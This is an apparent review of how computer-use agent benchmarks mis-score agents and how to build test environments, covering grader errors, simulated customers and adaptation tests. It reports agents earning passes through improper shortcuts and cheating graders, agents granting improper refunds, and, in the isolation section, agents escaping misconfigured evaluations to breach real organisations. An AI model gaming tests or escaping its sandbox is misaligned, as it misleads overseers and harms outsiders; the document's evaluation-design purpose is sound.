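In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models read every trajectory, with its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the cases, including all those on which the models disagreed. Of the 150 failure verdicts, 15.3% were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the 150 cases, the agent had done the task but the grader did not detect it. In the other 4.7%, the environment had blocked the task or the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

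The error rates varied with the kind of check. In WebArena, which matches answers and web addresses among other things, 5 of 23 sampled failures were actually correct work. In OSWorld, which inspects the final state of a virtual computer, 8 of 57 were. In WorkArena, which checks particular fields in business records, none of the 24 were, though a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. Because the sample contained only recorded failures, it can't be used to estimate how often these graders accept bad work.

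A correct grader can also become wrong over time. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld no longer worked because the websites had changed since the checks were written. As a result, the benchmark underestimated one agent's success on these tasks by 28 percentage points.

Software tests written for another purpose have the same weakness. SWE-bench Pro takes its programming tasks from the history of real projects, where a test often checks one particular change. OpenAI had recommended it as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by software agents, supervised by a researcher, classed 200 of these (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task and classed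 249 (34.1%) as broken.

Some tests required details that weren't in the instructions, some instructions omitted requirements or were misleading, and some tests covered too little, so incomplete work passed. The two reviews differed most on the last flaw. It was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Neither review examined the 445 unflagged tasks closely, so more tasks may be broken. Another audit of the whole set, reported on the forum LessWrong in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

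Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 tasks are broken, a model at 80.3% must have passed at least 56 of them, and if 249 are broken, at least 105. These may include correct solutions that happened to fit an over-strict test and incomplete solutions that a lenient test accepted, and the score counts both as passes.

### Failed work that graders accept

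The checklist's best-known finding concerns the airline part of τ-bench, where users in 38% of the tasks request something that the agent must refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader counted an unchanged database as success. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns empty replies therefore passes 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passes 35%. In the retail part, which has far fewer refusal tasks, the empty-reply agent would pass only 6%.

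That flaw comes from a missing requirement, but other graders check the right thing too loosely. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, ran each program on random inputs that varied the numbers but not the shape of the data, which overstated correctness by about 31 percentage points. When a grader only searches a reply for the right phrase, an agent can pass by listing every possible answer.

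Language-model judges also tend to accept attempts that failed. Froger and colleagues tested this for Gaia2 by labelling 450 trajectories by hand and running two graders on them: their own verifier, which compares attempts against required events, and a language model prompted with all the criteria and the agent's actions. The verifier's *precision*, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, was 0.99, against 0.53 for the language model. Its *recall*, the share of successful attempts that it accepted, was 0.95, against 0.83. The verifier agreed with the human labels in 98% of cases, and the language model in 72%.

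These figures allow a tester to work out how each grader would distort a score. Let $r$ be the recall and $f$ the share of failed attempts that the grader accepts. For an agent whose true success rate is $S$, the tester measures

$$\hat{S} = rS + f(1 - S).$$

The reported agreement, precision and recall imply that about 31% of the 450 attempts succeeded and that the lone judge accepted about a third of the failed ones. Gaia2's verifier accepted fewer than 1% of the failed attempts. An agent that actually succeeds in 5% of its tasks would score about 35% with the lone judge and between 5% and 6% with the verifier. The verifier's precision is based on only one or two errors among the roughly 130 attempts it accepted, and its developers measured it on their own benchmark, so its precision may differ on other tasks.

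For a test with a changed environment, the difference between the original and the changed tasks matters most. If the grader makes errors at the same rates in both, then

$$\hat{S}_{\text{base}} - \hat{S}_{\text{changed}} = (r - f)\,(S_{\text{base}} - S_{\text{changed}}).$$

For the lone judge, $r - f$ is about 0.5. With such a judge, the drop of 16 percentage points that Singh and colleagues measured on altered command-line tasks would have looked like 8 points, making the agents seem more adaptable than they were. A grader can also exaggerate a drop if the change leads agents to valid solutions that it does not recognise. An agent that succeeds in 56% of both the original and the changed tasks would appear to lose between 5 and 6 points if the grader's recall fell from 0.95 on the original tasks to 0.85 on the changed ones.

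### Unearned passes

An agent can also pass without doing the intended work, even when the grader looks correct. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call this an *unearned pass*. The agent may have found the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look, or the grader may have accepted incomplete work. They reserve "violation" for cases with evidence that the agent knowingly chose an improper method and that the method affected its grade.

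The share of passed tasks with at least one violation varied widely across 3,810 passing trajectories from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose from 24% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it was 2% for GPT-5.1, 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13%. The runs did not all have the same tools and network access, so the figures describe these particular runs more than the models.

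The method has had only a small check, in which two of the researchers labelled 39 trajectories and agreed on 34 of them about whether the pass was legitimate. They work at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro. Still, illegitimate passes can matter a lot to a ranking. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had committed a violation on 12 of those. Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the newer model was worse at programming.

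Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that an audit has to establish that a shortcut existed, that the agent used it and that the grader gave credit for the result. If an agent opens a file that it should not have been able to see but never uses the contents, its pass is still earned. They examined 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks and found that agents had used shortcuts in about two thirds of the trajectories from one benchmark and two thirds of the tasks in another. Where they could compare scores on the same task with and without the shortcut, the shortcut had added between 0.45 and 1.00 to the score, where 1.00 is full credit.

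In another audit, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) found that only 19 of 84 recorded passes on a benchmark of professional tasks cleared all four of their checks. Some of the other 65 may still have been earned, because one check required the agent's result to stay the same over five runs, and an agent that passed four times in five would fail it even if it had earned every pass. The other checks still found real problems, including recorded passes that scored zero when the team reran the benchmark's own grader on the saved output.

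The rates range from 0% to 73%, so a tester cannot correct a score by subtracting a typical figure. Stricter checks of the final state do not solve the problem either, because the final database and the replies can be identical whether or not the agent did the work, as with the memorised order number 1042. The tester has to read the trajectory or run the task again with a different order number.

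### Reading the trajectories

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that testers should routinely read what agents did, with help from language models when there is too much for people to read. In their main demonstration, on the airline part of τ-bench, they looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that better agents failed more often than weaker ones, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. They used these tasks to develop criteria for two language-model judges, then checked the results by hand.

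They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions contradicted the policy. Eight gave ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. Across 13 models, agents passed an average of 20.8% of tasks five times out of five on the full set, and 40.0% on the remaining 25 tasks. Both figures correspond to about ten tasks, so the share roughly doubled because removing the faulty tasks halved the total but took away almost no successes. The doubling is therefore only as reliable as the judgement that those 25 tasks were faulty. Cuadron and colleagues had independently reported many of the same faults, which supports that judgement.

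The trajectories also showed how agents failed. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old now, but a shop would still want to know whether its agent fails by giving money away or by asking the customer to call back.

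Critics object that judging the process will penalise valid solutions that the judge did not expect. If the customer gets the right refund, they argue, it shouldn't matter how the agent found the order. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and that a success which depends on a quirk of the test may not survive a small change. This is convincing when the agent has memorised an order number, but much less so when it has discovered a faster search function that the real shop's software also has. A fair rule is to ask whether the same method would work in actual use and whether the shop would permit it. The objection does apply to graders that prescribe a fixed sequence of tool calls, which Microsoft also advises against. Luo and colleagues instead read trajectories for specific prohibited acts and presume a pass to be legitimate until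 there is evidence against it, which leaves agents free to choose their own route.

One objection to using language models to read trajectories is that those models need a grader too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that finding one kind of behaviour in a finished record is easier than doing the task. That is plausible for a narrow question, such as whether the customer agreed before the refund, but the evidence is less favourable for false claims of success. Sediqin and colleagues cite work by Advani and colleagues in which no arrangement of judges scored above 0.65, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, because the judges put too much weight on confident language. Judges should therefore see the final records as well as the conversation.

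### Checks before trusting a grader

Most of the failures in this section would have come to light in a few days of deliberate testing. Before comparing any agents, a tester can do the following:

1. Run a reference solution for every task, in the original and the changed environment, and confirm that it passes. Then try a second valid solution that looks as different as possible.
2. Run an agent that does nothing, one that refuses every request and one that reports success without acting. If any of them passes a task, the grader lacks a requirement.
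3. Alter the reference solution in ways that should not matter, such as the order of independent steps, and in ways that should, such as the amount or the card. The developers of Gaia2's verifier tested it like this before they turned to real attempts, according to *ARE* (2025).
4. Label a random sample of real attempts by hand, without looking at the grader's verdicts, and estimate $r$ and $f$ separately for original and changed tasks. The sample has to include both passes and failures. Even 100 failed attempts with no wrong acceptance only show, with 95% confidence, that $f$ is below about 3%.
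5. Run the grader twice on the same saved attempts. If a verdict changes, find out why before testing any agent.
6. Read the trajectories for tasks that no agent passes, and for tasks that weak agents pass more often than strong ones.
7. Read a sample of passing trajectories again for every new model, since a flaw that no earlier agent noticed may be one that the next agent uses.

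## Building the test environment

A grader that compares the shop's final records with the correct ones needs a shop whose records the agent can change. The tester can write a simulator, a program that imitates the shop's database and tools. She can instead install a separate copy of the software the shop uses, or let the agent work in the live shop with real orders and customers.

### Simulator, copy or live system

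| | Written simulator | Isolated copy | Live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Only what the author thought to include | Real software with invented data | Complete |
| Repeatability | Exact, if the author also controls the clock and the random numbers | High, as long as every software version stays fixed | Low, because other people keep changing it |
| Cost | Work to write, cheap to run | Work to install and to restore after each attempt | Little to build, a lot to supervise and check |
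| Safety | Mistakes damage only invented records | Safe if the copy cannot reach anything outside | Mistakes affect real people |

τ-bench is a written simulator, so the tester knows every record in its database and can restore it at once. In exchange, nothing goes wrong in the shop unless an author thought of it. If nobody wrote a refund that hangs for a minute and then goes through twice, no agent will ever have to deal with one.

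Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, runs real software in containers, which are sealed packages of programs and files. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, use real desktop programs such as LibreOffice, but the researchers rebuilt 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, and host these versions themselves. Live sites change and block automated visitors, and a tester can't restore an account's history after each attempt.

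A copied environment can still change if it fetches anything from outside. Terminal-Bench 2.0 fixed the software in its containers but left them connected to the internet, and Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that outside resources had since changed for nine tasks. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects of various kinds in 28 of the 89 tasks. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but barely altered the ranking (rank correlation 0.958). The defects would therefore have mattered little to a buyer who only wanted to know which agent was best, but an agent's measured success rate could have been 12 points too low.

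To compare an original environment with a changed one, the tester has to keep everything except the change the same, which is impossible on a live system. The comparison should therefore be run in a simulator or a copy of the system. A small, supervised live trial can come afterwards.

### State, tools, reset and limits

The starting state should include whatever makes the real job difficult. For the refund task, that includes last year's kettle order and the mugs in the same parcel. *OSWorld 2.0* builds each workspace around one invented person, whose files, messages and account records agree on dates, amounts and identification numbers. If two records contradicted each other by accident, the agent could be right to stop and ask, but the grader would count that as a failure. In one task, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to pick the right amount out of messy receipts, trace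 the order through email and bank records, and find an employee's details in an earlier report.

The choice of tools affects which ability the test measures. In March 2026, the company Sierra released τ³-bench, the third version of the benchmark that Yao and colleagues began. It adds a bank with 698 internal documents, and the agent learns of some tools only by reading those documents. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of these tasks, and 40% when the testers gave it the right documents. Changing the tools can also turn the same set of tasks into a different test. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports runs on OSWorld 2.0 in which the agent could issue shell commands as well as use the mouse and keyboard. Most of the official baselines had only the mouse and keyboard, so the scores are not directly comparable.

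Each attempt should start from the same state, which may take more than restoring the database. The tester also has to clear the simulated customer's memory of the last conversation and delete any notes the agent left behind, unless the aim is to measure learning from one attempt to the next. The simplest method is to destroy the whole environment after each attempt, build a new one from a saved image, and confirm that its records match the stored starting state.

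An agent can fail a timed task because the machine is slow. In eight Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, at least one valid approach could not finish reliably with the time and hardware allowed. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers ran the tasks with far more time and hardware than necessary, then chose settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has a limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. *OSWorld 2.0* instead limits the number of steps, to 150, 300 or 500. A step limit doesn't depend on how busy the servers are, although an agent that makes several tool calls in one step may get more done. A strict time limit is fair when speed is part of the goal, for example if customers give up after ten minutes. Whatever the limit, the tester should tell the agent what it is, as Terminal-Bench has done since version 3.0, so that the agent can plan sensibly.

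Changing any of these settings can make old results unusable. Terminal-Bench numbers its versions so that users know whether they can reuse old results. If the first number changes, the tasks or the environment have changed, and users must run the agents again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved results, and if the third changes, they can keep the old scores. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*.

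### Seeds and events

A simulator does not repeat itself exactly unless its author controls every input. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, describe one step of an environment by a rule of the form

$$(s_{t+1},\, o_t) = F(s_t, a_t, \xi_t).$$

The new state $s_{t+1}$ and the agent's observation $o_t$ depend on the old state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and other inputs $\xi_t$, such as the time. If $\xi_t$ is fixed, the same action in the same state always has the same result.

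Testers can easily forget to control the clock. If the database stores the kettle's delivery as a calendar date and the shop takes today's date from the computer, the correct outcome changes from a refund to a refusal 12 days after the tester wrote the task. The shop therefore needs its own clock, which the tester sets at the start of each attempt.

Chance events, such as a slow reply from the refund service, can come from a pseudorandom generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same *seed*. Two agents tested with seed 7 therefore face the same shop. But if one generator supplies all the random numbers, an agent that makes an extra search uses up a number, and every later event gets a different one. The refund service might then fail for this agent and work for the other. Using a separate generator for each kind of event prevents this. Seeding the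 shop doesn't make the agent or a simulated customer repeatable, because the models' replies still vary. Repeated attempts with one seed measure that variation, and attempts with different seeds also test the agent in different shops.

Some events should happen while the agent is working. In the expense claim, a new email arrives partway through and changes what the agent has to do. *OSWorld 2.0* treats this separately from "streaming", where the screen changes between when the agent looks and when it clicks, but the task stays the same.

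The tester also has to decide what triggers an event. If the customer's second message arrives after ten minutes, a fast agent may already have finished, which makes its test easier. Sending the message when the agent first opens an order means every agent gets it at the same point in the job. An agent that never opens an order would miss it, so the tester also needs to set a time when the message is sent regardless. The trajectory should record when the message arrived, so that a reader can tell whether the agent ignored it or never had the chance to see it.

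### Simulated customers

Hiring people to play customers in thousands of conversations is expensive, so most testers have a language model play the customers. Two studies in 2026 used people instead on τ-bench tasks.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. Simulated customers tend to be wordy, polite and forthcoming. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short and 49.0% were polite, compared with 29.0% and 15.3% of people's messages. Simulators often gave a full name, an email address and an order number at once, whereas a person might only ask for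 help with a return. When the first message includes the order number, the agent doesn't have to work out which purchase the customer means.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 retail tasks. They chose tasks whose success rates with a simulated customer were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The overall gap looks small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with the simulator had been 60%.

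Chance accounts for some of the first difference, because an agent may fail a task five times in a row through bad luck. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second difference. The simulated success rate over all 115 retail tasks was about 68%, so luck alone would tend to raise the success rate on a task that started at 60%. However, there were only three tasks at each level.

Changing the model that played the customer raised GPT-4o's success rate on the full retail set from 67.0% to 75.9%, so testers should use the same customer model for every agent they compare. The runs in *LongHorizon-Harness* used one model as the agent, the simulated user and the evaluator. If a tester compared two agents this way, each would have a different simulated user and a different evaluator.

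Testing with a single simulated customer also misses differences between people. Seshadri and colleagues found a success rate of 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people.

The success rates in the two studies are not comparable, since the agents and tasks differed. The participants in both were also playing a role. A real customer seeking a refund might be less patient than they were, but would know more about her order.

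An overly helpful simulated customer raises the agent's success rate in both the original and the changed shop, so some of the error cancels out when the two are compared. The error doesn't cancel if the change makes the agent depend more on the customer. For example, once the refund tool requires a reason code, the agent has to find out why the customer is returning the kettle. A simulator that gives the reason in its first message removes the difficulty that the tester added.

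*OSWorld 2.0* limits this problem by giving the simulated user a fixed set of facts, which it reveals only when the agent asks. *τ²-bench*, the successor to Yao and colleagues' test, found that giving the simulated user its own tools helped prevent serious errors, but had not yet tried this in the retail and airline tasks. Asking a model to behave more like a person is less reliable. When Zhou and colleagues wrote such a prompt from their own findings and tried it on 50 tasks, some habits became more human, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

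### Environments that a language model simulates

A language model can simulate the shop as well as the customer. It reads the agent's refund request and invents the shop's response, so nobody has to write a database or tools. Liu and colleagues tested how accurately models do this, using 400 tool calls from 167 small programmed environments. For each call, they gave seven models the exact records before the call, the call itself and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and every change to the records. They ran the real code to obtain the correct answers.

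| Number of changes to the records | Share of samples in which the model got the new records right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

Across all calls that changed something, the models predicted the result correctly in 10% to 23% of cases, and in 19% to 25% when they could reason first. Accuracy does not fall steadily as the number of changes grows, partly because some calls with many changes follow a simple pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. A refund is harder to predict if it changes the payment, the order, the stock count, the support case and the customer's balance, each in a different way.

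The scoring counted a prediction as wrong if any field was wrong, and some fields held clock times that no model could have predicted. Such fields appeared in 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. Counting those failures as correct would raise GPT-5.4's accuracy on these calls from 19% to about 42%, which is still far too low for a test environment.

The agent would also have no way to see many of the errors. For four of the seven models, 50% to 64% of the failures with three or more changes came with a correct reply. The agent would read that its refund had gone through while the shop recorded something else, and the grader would then count the error against the agent. The models in this test always received the true state before each step. A running simulation would probably do worse, because each wrong state would become the starting point for the next step.

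The researchers also trained a small model for the job. It scored 45.3% overall, slightly above the best large model's 42.3%, but at five changes it was right only 2% of the time. Testers should therefore keep the records and tools in ordinary code and use a language model only for the customer's messages.

### Proof that the task can be done

A failed attempt is evidence about the agent only if success was possible. Running a reference solution proves that some sequence of actions satisfies the grader, but not that an agent could find it, because the solution's author knows things that the agent has to discover. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), for example, the written instruction is the only specification the agent sees. Someone who has not read the solution should therefore try the task with the same instruction and tools as the agent.

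For *OSWorld 2.0*, two people independently completed each task, and several strong agents then attempted it. The designers revised tasks that caused disagreement and removed any that remained ambiguous or impossible. Terminal-Bench also runs a deliberately cheating agent on each new task, which can expose tasks that an agent could pass without doing the work. A tester who uses seeds has to run the reference solution on every seed, since one might generate a shop in which no refund is due.

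A human baseline is the result that people achieve under the agent's conditions. *OSWorld 2.0* gives a median time of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person, compared with about two minutes in the first version of the benchmark, but this figure is not a success rate. The people who checked the tasks can't supply a fair success rate, because the designers changed or dropped any tasks the checkers could not do. Measuring one requires new participants who have the skills of an ordinary clerk and work with the same instructions, tools, limits and grader as the agent.

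A human baseline would help to interpret the results. In June 2026, the best agent in *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. To fully complete a task, an agent must meet every checkpoint, and tasks have 27 checkpoints on average. If new human participants also missed a few, the strictness of the test would partly explain the low completion rate. The time people need for a task can't replace this baseline, since agents often failed tasks that people found easy.

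### Isolation

In 2026, AI agents got out of their test environments and reached real organisations. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation the same month. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

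A refund test is less dangerous than these tests of hacking ability, but a customer-service agent with a working email tool can still write to real people, and one with a real payment key can move real money. A test shop should therefore contain only invented people and companies, and no password or key that works outside it.

The environment should also block all outside connections by default, with controls that the agent can't change. Terminal-Bench's developers left the internet open so that agents could use their full set of tools, and told them not to look for solutions to the tasks. They found this "surprisingly effective", but an instruction is not enough because it works only if the agent obeys. If a task requires online manuals, the tester can store copies inside the environment, though this makes the test somewhat less realistic.

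Misconfiguration is an ordinary mistake, so the tester should check for it before every batch of runs. A small program run in the agent's place can try to contact an outside address that the tester owns, and the batch should start only if the program can't reach it. A monitor outside the environment should stop all the runs, not just the one that made contact, as soon as it detects outside contact.

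The messages that METR found also suggest that attempts should be isolated from one another. Agents that share information can help each other escape, and their results are no longer independent, which makes the success rate look more certain than it is. Grading should be isolated too. Terminal-Bench copies the agent's finished work into a separate container for grading, which prevents many forms of cheating and lets the developers regrade old work when they correct a test.

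### A sample specification

The design for the kettle refund fits on a page. Its numbers are only examples, and a tester should adjust the budget after trial runs with generous limits.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Handle this customer's request under the shop's policy." |
| Type | A written simulator with its records and tools in ordinary code. A language model plays only the customer. |
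| Starting state (seed 1) | 200 customers and 500 orders. The customer has order 1042, with a kettle at \$40 and a set of mugs, delivered 19 days ago, and a kettle order from last year. One support case is open. The shop's clock starts at a fixed date and time. |
| Tools | Find orders by email address, open an order, read the policy, issue a refund, write to the customer, close the case. |
| Permitted actions | The agent may read this customer's orders, ask her questions and refund an item to the original card once she agrees. The simulator also carries out wrong refunds, so that the grader can detect them. |
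| Customer | One fixed model version for all agents. She first says only that she wants to send the kettle back. If the agent asks, she gives her email address, the approximate delivery date and her reason. |
| Seeds | 1 to 20. Each seed sets the names, order numbers, order of search results and delays, with a separate generator for each. The grader's expected records follow from the seed. |
| Event | Only in seeds 11 to 20. When the agent first opens an order, or after its tenth tool call at the latest, the customer writes that she wants to return the mugs too. |
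| Budget | 40 tool calls, 15 messages to the customer and 30 minutes. The agent knows these limits. The reference solution needs six tool calls. |
| Stopping rule | The attempt ends when the agent closes the case or exhausts any part of the budget. The grader then checks the records as they stand. If the simulator crashes, the tester discards the attempt and repeats it with the same seed. |
| Reset | A new container for every attempt, with a check that the starting records match the stored ones. |
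| Isolation | No connection to the outside and no shared storage between attempts. The grader runs in a separate container. Any outside contact stops all runs. |
| Proof and baseline | The reference solution passes on all 20 seeds. Ten clerks who have not seen it each handle two different seeds under the agent's conditions. |

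## Changing the environment while keeping the goal fixed

The 20 seeds in the sample specification give the shop different names, order numbers and delays, but much the same method works for all of them. An agent could pass every one and still fail once the refund tool starts rejecting calls without a reason code. Testers can expose this by giving the agent the same request in the original shop and in an altered one, but the comparison is worthless if the alteration makes the task impossible or has no effect on it. For example, every agent fails if the refund tool breaks down and the policy offers no other way to pay, while results stay the same if the tester renames a tool that no agent uses.

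### What a change can touch

Singh and colleagues sort changes into four kinds, which they call perception, control, constraints and dynamics.

| What changes | In the kettle shop | In a command-line task |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes (perception) | The order page shows the dispatch date where it used to show the delivery date | Log files use another text encoding, so a plain search finds nothing |
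| How it can act (control) | The refund tool requires a reason code | The usual command for starting a server in the background refuses to run |
| What is permitted or feasible (constraints) | The refund tool pays at most \$30 per call, so a \$40 refund takes two | The output directory is read-only |
| How the environment responds (dynamics) | The refund tool replies "accepted" but pays only after a second, confirming call | A hidden setting makes the archiving program add a prefix to every file name |

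These categories overlap, since one could also call the reason code a constraint. Sorting the changes is still useful because an agent may cope with one kind and not another, and an average hides this. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports results by kind of change for 17 robot-control models. One of them, π0.5, had an average success rate of 67%. It succeeded in 93% of its attempts at the unaltered tasks and did equally well when the testers reworded the instruction beforehand. Its success rate fell to 43% when they changed what it could see, and to 1% under the benchmark's one static change to how actions were executed.

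### Before or during the attempt

The effect of a change also depends on when it happens, so a tester can't infer the effect of a late change from that of an early one. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes several changes both as static shifts, in place from the start, and as runtime interventions, made during the attempt. LingBot-VA, the model with the highest success rate on the unaltered tasks, succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the object that receives the item was in a new position from the start, but in only 29.2% when the position changed partway through. The pattern reversed for the camera view, with 6.3% success when the view was altered from the start and 60.8% when it changed during the attempt. Perhaps the robot had already done much of the task with its usual view by then.

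A change also has to happen before the agent finishes the task. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had five language models play a grid game in which the player collects key fragments and leaves through a door. The conditions change every 25 steps, the player jumps to another square every 50 steps, and the player's abilities drift every 100 steps, so that moves fail more often or scanning uses more resources. But on the smallest grid, the successful attempts of the four stronger models took only 23 to 43 steps on average, so they typically ended before the first jump and long before any drift. Success rates on that grid therefore mostly reflect how well the models search a noisy, partly hidden grid. The game also records environment shifts in a log that the player can read, so a model doesn't have to discover them itself.

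The tester can avoid the first problem by tying the change to the agent's progress, as with the customer's second message in the sample specification. The tester should also report how many attempts reached the change.

### Conditions for a valid change

A drop in success is evidence about adaptation only if the changed task meets four conditions:

1. The goal and the success criterion stay the same. If the shop shortened its return period to 14 days, the right response to a kettle that arrived 19 days ago would be a refusal, which is a different job.
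2. An agent that does not know about the change in advance can still do the task.
3. The change defeats the method that used to work.
4. The two versions differ in nothing else. They use the same harness and the same limits, and the limits leave room for the extra steps that a detour takes.

Breaking the third condition makes agents look more adaptable than they are. Suppose the changes interfere with an agent's method in only half of the tasks and lower its success rate on those tasks by 30 percentage points. The tester will measure a drop of 15 points across all tasks.

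That condition is also the hardest to meet, because which changes matter depends on the agent's method and can't be determined from the instruction alone. If the shop's search by email address stops returning recent orders, an agent that relies on that search has to find the order another way, while one that asks the customer for the order number won't encounter the problem.

One approach is to list the changes in advance and check each altered task by hand. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* did this for 1,648 tasks. In six rounds of review, the team watched 19,776 recorded attempts, more than 82 hours of video, and corrected or removed the tasks that had become impossible or ambiguous. Command-line tasks are too varied for such a list, so Singh and colleagues start from what a successful agent did.

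### How AGNI makes a changed task

Their program, AGNI (short for Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), uses the language model GPT-5.5 for every step that needs judgement. In one of its tasks, an agent has to start a server that keeps track of machine-learning experiments, train a small model and register it there. The steps are as follows:

1. *Collect successes.* GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails, because a success rate of zero cannot fall any further.
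2. *Extract assumptions.* GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and the reference solution, and lists what they relied on although the instruction never promised it. Agents usually started the server with `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running in the background, and so assumed that `nohup` works.
3. *Propose changes.* For each of the four kinds that applies, GPT-5.5 writes five descriptions of a change that would break an assumption. AGNI removes near-duplicates and those that seem hard to build or unlikely to affect the agent.
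4. *Build one.* GPT-5.5 edits the environment and writes an adapted reference solution. In the server task, it put a script in the way that rejects the usual `nohup` call. Starting the server without `nohup` still works.
5. *Run both reference solutions.* The original one must now fail and the adapted one must pass.
6. *Try it without a hint.* GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times with the original instruction, and at least one attempt must pass.
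7. *Read the attempts.* Every passing attempt must show that the agent met the change and dealt with it. If any attempt tried to cheat the grader, even without success, AGNI discards the task.

If $S$ is the original reference solution, $S'$ the adapted one and $E'$ the changed environment, step 5 requires

$$G(S, E') = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad G(S', E') = 1.$$

This step shows that the task is possible and that one old method no longer works. Another old method might still work, so step 7 checks for that. Step 6 guards against an adapted solution that only its author could have thought of.

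AGNI produced 345 pairs of original and changed tasks for evaluation. Of these, 118 come from TB-Lite, 87 from Terminal-Bench 2, and 140 from Endless Terminals, a large collection of generated tasks.

### Gap, gain and recovery

Let $P_{\text{base}}$ be an agent's success rate on the original tasks and $P_{\text{novel}}$ its rate on the changed ones. Singh and colleagues also use a third version, in which the instruction states exactly what has changed but gives no advice on how to respond. The success rate there is $P_{\text{disc}}$, for "disclosed". From these rates they calculate the *adaptation gap*, the *disclosure gain* and the *recovery fraction*:

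$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{disc}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}.$$

If an agent succeeds in 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the changed tasks, and 81% of the changed tasks when told about the change, the gap is 30 points and the gain is 21, so telling it about the change recovers 70% of the loss. This percentage is useless when the gap is close to zero, because it then depends mostly on chance differences in the gap and the gain.

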